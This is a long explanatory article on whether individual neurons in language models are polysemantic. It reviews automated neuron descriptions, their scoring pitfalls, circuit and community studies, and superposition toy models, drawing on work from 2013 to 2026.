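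The neuron's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match. The method worked well on neuron 131 in layer 5, for example. GPT-4 described the neuron as responding to citations, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows it firing on a reference to the Testament of Moses.

The score doesn't show whether a description is too narrow or too broad. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on 4 of 100 tokens and doesn't fire on the rest. A description that fits one of those four tokens and no others gets a correlation of 0.49. A description that fits all four, but also 12 tokens on which the neuron doesn't fire, gets 0.47.

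A more demanding test is to replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while the model runs, and measure how much the output changes. This takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute.

### One neuron with many triggers

The procedure can go wrong, as with neuron 111 in layer 1 of a 70-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found neurons like this one while looking for units that respond to compound terms such as "prime factors". On test phrases, many neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its two words. Based on that test alone, a researcher would have labeled neuron 111 "prime factors".

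On 300 million tokens of more varied text, the neuron also fired on many unrelated fragments, including part of "International Coven". On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words that start with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who saw only these top examples would label the neuron as detecting a piece of a German word, and would not guess that "prime factors" also activates it.

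The test on new text can miss the mistake, depending on how researchers choose that text. Bills and colleagues had one version of the test that used five random excerpts, 320 tokens in total, and another that added five of the neuron's top excerpts. The random excerpts would almost certainly contain neither "Schönheit" nor "prime factors". For neuron 111, the top excerpts would mostly contain the German words again, so the incomplete label could get a high score.

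### Patterns in random directions

A pattern among the examples that most activate a neuron also needs to be compared with the patterns found along random directions, each of which mixes many neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made this comparison in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using a network trained on handwritten digits. The images that most activated a single neuron shared a feature, such as a diagonal straight stroke, but so did the images that scored highest along a random direction. They concluded that "the natural basis is not better than a random basis" for inspecting the network. However, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a later finding that single neurons in vision networks match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do.

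In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in BERT, a 2018 Google language model that learned to fill in missing words. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated each neuron most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. Its top sentences from novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

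Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%), and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). The patterns were therefore mostly real, but neurons were no more likely to show them than random directions. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

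Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences farthest out in any direction therefore tend to come from a small cluster of similar ones, and that cluster differs between datasets.

The study is strong evidence against trusting top examples from a single corpus, but much weaker evidence about MLP neurons, because its "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a special token at the start of the sentence. Like the coordinates of a residual stream, these have no strong reason to be more meaningful than other directions. They still had some stable meaning. For about 0.8% of pairs of a coordinate and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent in all four collections as the coordinate increased, and for another 0.8%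 it became steadily rarer in all four. Such agreement would almost never occur by chance.

### Heavy mixing early, some specialists later

Gurnee and colleagues studied MLP neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They started with more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech, and looked for neurons that tracked them, rather than starting with a neuron and looking for its meaning. For each property, they trained simple classifiers to detect it using only a few neurons, a method called sparse probing. If a classifier works well with one neuron, that neuron tracks the property, at least on the test data.

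In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons like number 111, which fire on many unrelated word combinations. The model can still tell these combinations apart by using several neurons together. For "social security", they show three neurons that each respond to many other things, some more strongly than to "social security" itself. Yet the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. This kind of code suits word combinations because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. Two phrases therefore never have to share neurons at the same position, which was the problem with "dog" and "French" in the four-unit code.

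Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to specialize. One fired on French text, and another fired on the word "return" only in the programming language Go. Ablating a French neuron in the smallest model, which has 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected the loss on other text. Ablating one in the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, raised the loss by only 0.2%, so a neuron can be specialized without being very important.

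Even the French neuron sometimes fired outside French text, for example on French names. Gurnee and colleagues believed it was monosemantic but said this was extremely hard to prove, because it would require ruling out very rare triggers in billions of tokens. Their method also selects the best neuron for each property, so it shows that specialized neurons exist but not how common they are.

### Low scores across whole models

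Bills and colleagues labeled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). The score is the correlation between a neuron's predicted and actual activations, so at 0.15 the predictions account for only about 2% of the variation. Around 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the team applied the method to larger models.

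A low score can have causes other than polysemanticity, although these results are often taken as evidence of it. The description may be poor, or GPT-4 may fail to apply a good one. OpenAI also mentions, in its announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that a neuron could represent a single concept for which people have no word. Human explanations also scored low, though higher than GPT-4's.

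The team also searched for directions that are easy to describe. Starting from a random direction in layer 10, they repeatedly wrote a description and adjusted the direction to fit it better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons in that layer. Simple descriptions can fit some directions far better than they fit a typical neuron. But the search optimized this score, so the high scores don't establish that the model uses those directions.

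High scores were also unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the neurons with the most confident explanations fire on all text about their supposed concept and on nothing else. They also intervened on the neurons to see whether they affect how the model handles the concept. The explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the causal effect the explanations implied.

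A score also depends on how researchers build the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, re-examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. The released files list each neuron's five top excerpts first, so Chen tried a rule that predicts 1 for every token in those excerpts and 0 for everything else. This rule uses neither the description nor the words of the text, yet it averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used it. The descriptions still contain information, since a newer commercial model averaged 0.197 when predicting from the correct descriptions and 0.017 from shuffled ones.

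Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment more than any automatic score, so one of the team rated both neurons and features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the neurons' activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The rater saw examples from 11 equal intervals between zero and each unit's maximum activation, so that weak activations would count too, and didn't know which kind of unit the examples came from. Units scored highest when a specific description fit both their activations and their effect on the output. The median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14, which means that the rater couldn't suggest what it might represent, while the median feature scored 12.

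The difference is large, but it comes from one rater's scores for 412 intervals across 162 neurons and features. The model had a single layer with only 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A model this small has few neurons to represent many distinctions, so its median neuron may not be typical of neurons in a model with hundreds of thousands.

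### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description can't adequately cover a neuron with two clear meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a method that allows five descriptions per neuron. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the 1% with the highest average activation for a neuron, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and asks a language model to describe each cluster.

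To test a description, another language model writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a random text does, so a useless description should get about 0.5. The table gives averages for neurons from early, middle and late layers:

| Model | Best of PRISM's five descriptions | Average of the five | Best method with one description |
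|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The first column favors PRISM because it counts only the best of five descriptions. With ten test texts and 1,000 random ones, the best of five useless descriptions would score about 0.61 on average by chance. Both models score above that level, so PRISM finds real triggers. But for Llama, the average description is barely better than chance, which suggests that many of the five describe nothing that reliably activates the neuron.

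Kopf and colleagues also compared the five descriptions PRISM gives each neuron and treated low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity. One neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had called possibly monosemantic, received very different descriptions. Across models, similarity showed no consistent trend from early to late layers, which doesn't support a general rule that neurons in early layers mix more meanings. However, Gurnee and colleagues studied particular kinds of neurons, and Kopf and colleagues tested a small selection from three layers per model. PRISM always produces five descriptions, so it can't be used to count a neuron's meanings.

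*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary. It splits an initial broad description of what activates a neuron into separate conditions, then groups similar ones. It found about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, smaller models from Google and Alibaba. These counts also depend on the sample of text and on how readily the system merges conditions, so they are more useful for comparing models than for establishing how many meanings a neuron truly has.

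### Choices that change the answer

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on how weak an activation is counted. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples, and that their other meanings appear only at lower activations. Cammarata, a member of the team behind the GPT-2 XL study, argues in the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that weak activations are mostly responses to related things. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

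The threshold researchers choose also affects which activations they examine. Suppose that, out of 10,000 texts, a neuron's activation is 10 on one, 1 on another 99, and less on the rest. Those 100 texts make up its top 1%, but only one is above half of its maximum. Sampling from the top 1% would therefore give mostly weak activations, while sampling above half the maximum would exclude them. Kopf and colleagues checked their own samples for extremely steep drops in activation and found few.

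The mix of texts in a test set can also make a neuron seem more specific than it is. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of titles that the neuron detects with the share of its detections that are titles.) Yet titles made up less than half of its activations in the underlying data. This can happen when titles are rare. If a neuron fires on 95% of title tokens and 0.1% of other tokens, it looks almost perfect on a test set that is half titles. But if only one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, slightly more than half of its activations will be on other text.

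Most of this neuron's other activations were on section titles, so the broader concept "title" would cover both, as "European capital" covered "Rome", "Paris" and "Madrid". The choice of concept also matters when a neuron responds to similar idioms in two languages, or to words that share a form but not a meaning. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that matter to a model's computation but don't fit human categories, and note that researchers have hardly explored them. But almost any neuron could count as monosemantic if the concept is defined broadly enough, so a description is more informative if it also predicts which texts won't activate the neuron.

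Finally, a neuron's triggers may look unrelated because researchers look only at the text up to the point where it fires. OpenAI's team gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which could be predicting a capital letter or counting sentences. Researchers couldn't tell which from its activations alone. Cammarata describes a similar problem with the Titanic neuron. In many of the cases where it seemed to be doing unrelated jobs, the next word was "boat", which a tool that reads only the preceding text would miss. Cammarata's preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, found one main job for roughly 90% of neuron poles.

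## What a neuron contributes to the output: the evidence that most neurons have few roles

In 2026 several groups examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream and what later components do with it, rather than only the text that activates the neuron. They gave most weight to its strong activations. By this measure, most neurons seem to have only a few roles. Critics have mainly questioned how much this reveals about a whole model.

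Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model described earlier. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the output toward the token "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is the Gospel of John. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John".

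### What a neuron can write

A neuron's output vector w is fixed, which limits how it can serve two unrelated purposes. Both purposes may require the same output, as with "John". The neuron may add w for one purpose and subtract it for the other. Or w may be a mixture of two unrelated directions, such as one that promotes "John" and one that promotes a comma. Such a neuron would promote both tokens whenever it fired, and later components would have to cancel or ignore the wrong one.

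Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

To read the output vectors, they used the J-lens, a method that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Elie explains the calculation in *J-space, open models*. One nudges the residual stream at some layer and records how the vector at the final layer moves. The average response over many positions and prompts is a matrix, and combining it with the model's last matrix shows which tokens a nudge tends to promote. For a neuron, the nudge is its output vector.

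Direct logit attribution skips the layers between a neuron and the output, so the J-lens should be better for interpreting neurons that act through later components. But the J-lens averages over contexts, so it can miss what a vector does in an unusual one. It also describes every effect as a list of tokens, which suits a neuron that promotes "John" better than one that, say, marks the start of a quotation for later layers.

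The sign of the activation matters too. The gate of the "John" neuron is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w. Reading w without checking the sign would give a list of tokens that the neuron suppresses.

This result is compatible with the higher counts from other studies. In *NeuronScope*, Liu and colleagues found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but they counted the kinds of text that activate a neuron, and a neuron can respond to five kinds of text by adding the same concept each time. The 1% figure is not the share of neurons with more than one role, because a neuron can have unrelated roles at its two poles without ever adding two concepts at once.

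Shone and Dunlap also tested whether an output means the same thing to different layers. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, in which case researchers would need a separate dictionary for each one. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is plausible, because a vector written in layer 10 usually remains in the stream at layer 25, so both layers have to cope with it. The coordinates of the stream are arbitrary, as the rotation example showed, but one rotation has to apply to all layers together, so a direction can still have a stable meaning. (Their third finding concerns facts, which involve many neurons with generally related meanings.)

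### Small circuits of neurons

Being able to read a neuron's output would help less if every behavior needed a large part of the network. Researchers had mostly built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders because they believed that circuits of neurons would be too large and too hard to read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons one simple behavior needs.

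Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", and after "The athletes that the managers like" it should prefer "do". They used four types of sentences like these. For each type, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the choice on 40 other pairs. The score was the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

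Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each one contributed to the score. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the singular sentence and 1 on the plural one, and the score rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation. The estimate is then (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The rate of 0.2 is hard to estimate because the network's nonlinear steps make it change as the activation changes. A common method averages the rate over several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds the nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the sentence being analyzed and needs only one calculation.

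They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, called the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. If the full model scores 4, the model with every neuron set to its average scores 0, and the circuit alone scores 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the score falls to 0.2, the remaining neurons account for 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 of the behavior. A perfect circuit would get 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

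Circuits of about 200 neurons, or about 0.04% of the model's 458,752, came close to perfect on both measures, and about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller, although researchers train sparse autoencoders to find sparse features.

Earlier comparisons favored the autoencoders partly because researchers had defined neurons as the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the stream. These coordinates are as arbitrary as the stream's own. When Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer instead, circuits became about 100 times smaller. The better ranking method closed the remaining gap.

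These circuits, though, explain only a contrast, not everything the model does with the sentence. The 200 neurons distinguish singular from plural, but the model couldn't run on them alone because it also depends on the attention heads and the average values of the neurons outside the circuit.

A second experiment used questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method found 257 important neurons for this question. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for capitals and one that promotes "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer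 for every group except the one for the concept "state". On a set of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

The interventions are good evidence that these neurons have the roles the groups suggest. They are weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the 23 neurons were the ones with good descriptions, and the circuit has another 234. Even some of the chosen descriptions fit poorly. One neuron in the "Austin" group was described as "words ending in 'un'", and its role became clear only from its place in the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

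### Strong activations and their roles

Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied neurons across the whole of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, not just for selected behaviors. For each token, a component called the router chooses which of the model's experts to run, and the chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons in each layer. When they kept the 320 strongest activations per layer and set the remaining 92.2% to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%.

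If the loss was originally 2 nats, it rose by 0.058 nats, so the correct token's probability fell by about 6% at a typical position. But an average can hide large errors. A rise of 5.8 nats at one token in a hundred, with no change elsewhere, would give the same average, and is enough to cut a probability of 0.9 to 0.003. Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on the model's abilities as modest.

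One study concludes that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This bears on the older dispute over weak activations, because their incoherence is less of a problem if the model barely uses them. But the pattern may not hold for every network or every definition of "strong". In some image models, the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and the inputs that cause lower activations are often very different from those that cause the highest.

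To find out what a neuron does when it is strongly active, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They repeated this on many texts and grouped the cases with similar connections into what they call modes. Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more causally important than the others. One neuron for "Colorado", for example, has a rare second mode for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

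They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- For detection, a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- For simulation, a model predicted the neuron's activation at each token, and the predictions replaced the real values. In the high-activation range, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
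- For synthesis, a model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. It will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its flags will be correct. Simulation is the most informative test because it measures whether a description captures what the model uses, but it is costly, and OpenAI's team mostly did without it in 2023. If switching a neuron off raises the loss by 0.1 and at most 0.08 of that can be recovered, a score of 73% means that the predicted activations recover about 0.058.

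All such scores need a baseline, because a score of 95% or 73% shows that neurons are special only if random directions score lower. In BERT, random directions produced patterns about as often as the coordinates that researchers called neurons. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of roles. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of interpretability method that can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead fish responding to photographs of people.)

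Cammarata, who co-wrote the Goodfire paper, had published the best-known estimate a month earlier. In the Qwen3-32B audits, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says that the 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the difference could come from the newer model, better tools or a different standard, but we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed.

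The 90% figure is a share of poles, not of neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those could still have two different jobs. The figure also depends on which weak activations count and on how broad "one thing" can be. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were relatively small. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and included a single number mainly because early readers wanted one. That number is best treated as an informed estimate, and the Goodfire paper is stronger evidence because it includes causal tests. The essay and the paper come from the same group, so the results from Arora and colleagues and from Shone and Dunlap are important as separate support.

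### How many neurons one prediction needs

The 92.2% figure comes from a single model whose design already limits which neurons can be active. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts on LessWrong as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they run all their neurons on every token, and six used experts. For each model, the group looked for the smallest number of neurons that kept the rise in loss within 2.9%.

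In Gemma 3, a family of dense models from Google, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. The share fell with size in all four dense families. But the largest Gemma model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was still about 20 times higher:

| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
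| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models leave a larger share of their neurons inactive on any given token, but the number of active neurons still rises. Which trend matters depends on the purpose, and a researcher who wants to explain a prediction cares more about the number. At one sentence per neuron, a full account of a single token in the largest Gemma model would take 286,000 sentences.

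Part of the increase may come from the test. Larger models usually have lower losses, so an allowance of 2.9% is smaller in nats for them. It is 0.087 nats at a loss of 3 and 0.058 nats at a loss of 2. A fixed allowance in nats might show slower growth, but it probably wouldn't remove a twentyfold difference.

The numbers are also far higher than the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, mostly because the two tests measure different things. Arora and colleagues kept the other neurons at their average values and looked at one choice between two verbs. The inneratom test sets the other neurons to zero and requires the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before, including its grammar, topic and style. A model can use a small circuit for one distinction and still need a very large number of neurons for the whole prediction.

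Even for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the figure depends on which neurons are counted. In addition to the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons that remained rose from 7.8% to about 18%. (This would follow if the shared expert had 512 neurons per layer, since 832 of 4,608 is 18%.) The group then ranked all the active neurons together, which is more efficient than keeping a fixed number in each layer, and needed 12% of them. So the model is still sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

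The router can also make neurons seem more selective than they are. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, that expert's neurons will fire mostly on code, even if they would respond to any kind of text. To check this, the group sorted the same tokens by similarity, using a standard clustering method instead of the router. In two expert-based models, the neurons then looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent clarity came from sorting the tokens. The group hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. The finding is a reason for caution about expert-based models in general, but it doesn't show that sorting explains Goodfire's result.

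Despite its title, the study measures only how many neurons a model needs, not whether each has one job. All 286,000 could in principle have clear roles. The group plans a separate labeling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

### From described neurons to an understood model

Researchers criticized Cammarata's essay before Goodfire published its technical results. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's processing, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2023 study that found neurons for French and for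 "prime factors", said the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture.

"Hunch" was a fair word for the essay in October, and close to Cammarata's own "working hypothesis", but it fits the evidence from November less well. Hilton's estimate is harder to assess, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model anyone understands. But it doesn't have to conflict with Cammarata's 90%, which concerns how many neuron poles have an identifiable job, while Hilton's estimate concerns how much of the model's processing people can explain. Someone could know the job of every neuron pole and still be unable to explain why the model produced a particular output.

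Nanda's reaction also fits a position that Google DeepMind's interpretability team took before the essay. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and others describe how the team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward methods that solve specific problems. Under that approach, clearer neurons are useful only if they help with a task.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their triggers and outputs and found some evidence that these neurons are useful in practice. At detecting harmful text, the neurons generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had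 received extra training. These uses require only a modest number of well-chosen neurons, so a researcher doesn't need to be able to explain the rest.

The more ambitious goal requires knowing how neurons work together, and Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is an open question. In another Goodfire paper, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified the neurons that influenced the prediction on each of ten million prompts, linked neurons that were influential together unusually often, and split the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons.

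One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Shilov and colleagues removed these neurons and measured the damage by the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. The median divergence was 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. They then kept only these six and four others that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was 0.053, so the prediction barely changed.

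Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, because the others made up for it. Someone who studied one of them alone could correctly describe it as promoting words that start with a vowel, but then conclude from an ablation that it hardly matters. Its importance shows only when the whole group is removed together.

Other groups of neurons have functions that would be hard to recognize from the individual neurons. Shilov and colleagues cite a finding that 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model carry out addition, both in arithmetic and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. These neurons respond to numbers in repeating patterns of different lengths. Someone could predict exactly which numbers activate one of them without knowing that the group adds.

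The groups found so far explain only part of what the model does. Some group of neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. A prompt counted only if removing the relevant layers changed the prediction substantially, so some prompts may have failed because those layers weren't needed. Shilov and colleagues think the other failures reflect both the limits of their search and processing that really involves many neurons.

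There are also many connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues traced the connections involved in subject-verb agreement, which a school grammar book can explain in a paragraph. Starting with 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce just over 80% of the behavior. Some of those connections may be redundant or follow a common pattern, but a list of neuron descriptions doesn't show that pattern.

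It is also unclear how accurate these descriptions are on unfamiliar input. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, one reason to study a model's internals is that models can behave in new ways outside their training data. A description based on ordinary text may miss a trigger that appears only in unfamiliar input, just as short samples missed the German words that activated the "prime factors" neuron. According to the same post, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures, though at least some transfer is likely.

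A more demanding test would replace many neurons at once with predictions from their descriptions. The 73% that Tigges and colleagues report is for one neuron at a time, with the rest of the model unchanged. If the errors of 100 equally important neurons were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total would be about 10 times the error of one neuron. If all the descriptions omitted the same thing, such as weak activations that add up to something useful, the total would be 100 times the error of one neuron. If the model still predicted text well after such a replacement, that would be strong evidence that the descriptions capture its computation.

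## Superposition: storing more concepts than there are dimensions

The neurons of Llama-3.1-8B far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream they write to. If most of them have a distinct role, as the Goodfire results suggest, the stream probably carries many more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used very small networks to show how this can work. Each feature gets its own direction, the directions overlap, and the resulting errors are tolerable because only a few features are present at a time. This arrangement, called superposition, became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. Researchers now disagree about whether it occurs among MLP neurons or only in the residual stream.

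### Nearly orthogonal directions

A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees. The squares of any direction's cosines with the d axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. Two random directions overlap by about the same amount. This overlap is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, which is far less than the 0.5 between "dog" and "Paris" in the four-unit code.

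A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions form about 500 billion pairs, and the closest pair would have a cosine of only about 0.11, an angle of 84 degrees. Careful placement can hardly lower the average overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit of n(n − d)/d for the total squared overlap of n directions of length 1 in d dimensions. For a million directions, this limit is only 0.4% below what random directions give. But a network could still give the largest overlaps to features that never occur together.

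Overlaps cause errors when a model reads a feature. Suppose k features are active in a space with d dimensions, each with strength 1, and a neuron reads the direction of an absent feature. The reading should be 0, but each active feature adds a positive or negative error of about 1/√d. These errors partly cancel, so the total is typically about √(k/d) in size. With 40 active features and about 4,000 dimensions, it is about 0.1.

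If the neuron counts a feature as present whenever the reading exceeds 0.5, an error of this size would produce about 0.2 false alarms on average across a million absent features. With 400 active features, the typical error rises to 0.31, and the same check would produce about 55,000 false alarms. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

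### Two features in one dimension

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had to compress a list of n features into d numbers and then restore it. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew exactly what the features were, which nobody knows for a language model. The input x holds the strengths of the features. A matrix W with one column per feature turns x into the shorter vector Wx, so each column is that feature's direction. The same matrix then reads the features back:

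x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training chooses W and b to minimize the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature i.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest interesting case, with two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. Let W = [1, −1] and b = 0, so the network stores the first feature as 1 and the second as −1:

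| Features | Probability | Stored number | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both off | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| only the first on | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| only the second on | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| both on | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are on, because 1 and −1 then cancel. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². If the network stored only the first feature and always output 0 for the second, it would be wrong by 1 whenever the second was on, so its expected squared error would be p. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error when p is below one half. At p = 0.01, it reduces the expected squared error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

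This code works only because of the ReLU. Without it, the second output would be −1 whenever the first feature was on alone. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains 99% at p = 0.01. A researcher who tried to recover the features by linear regression could wrongly conclude that the network stores them badly.

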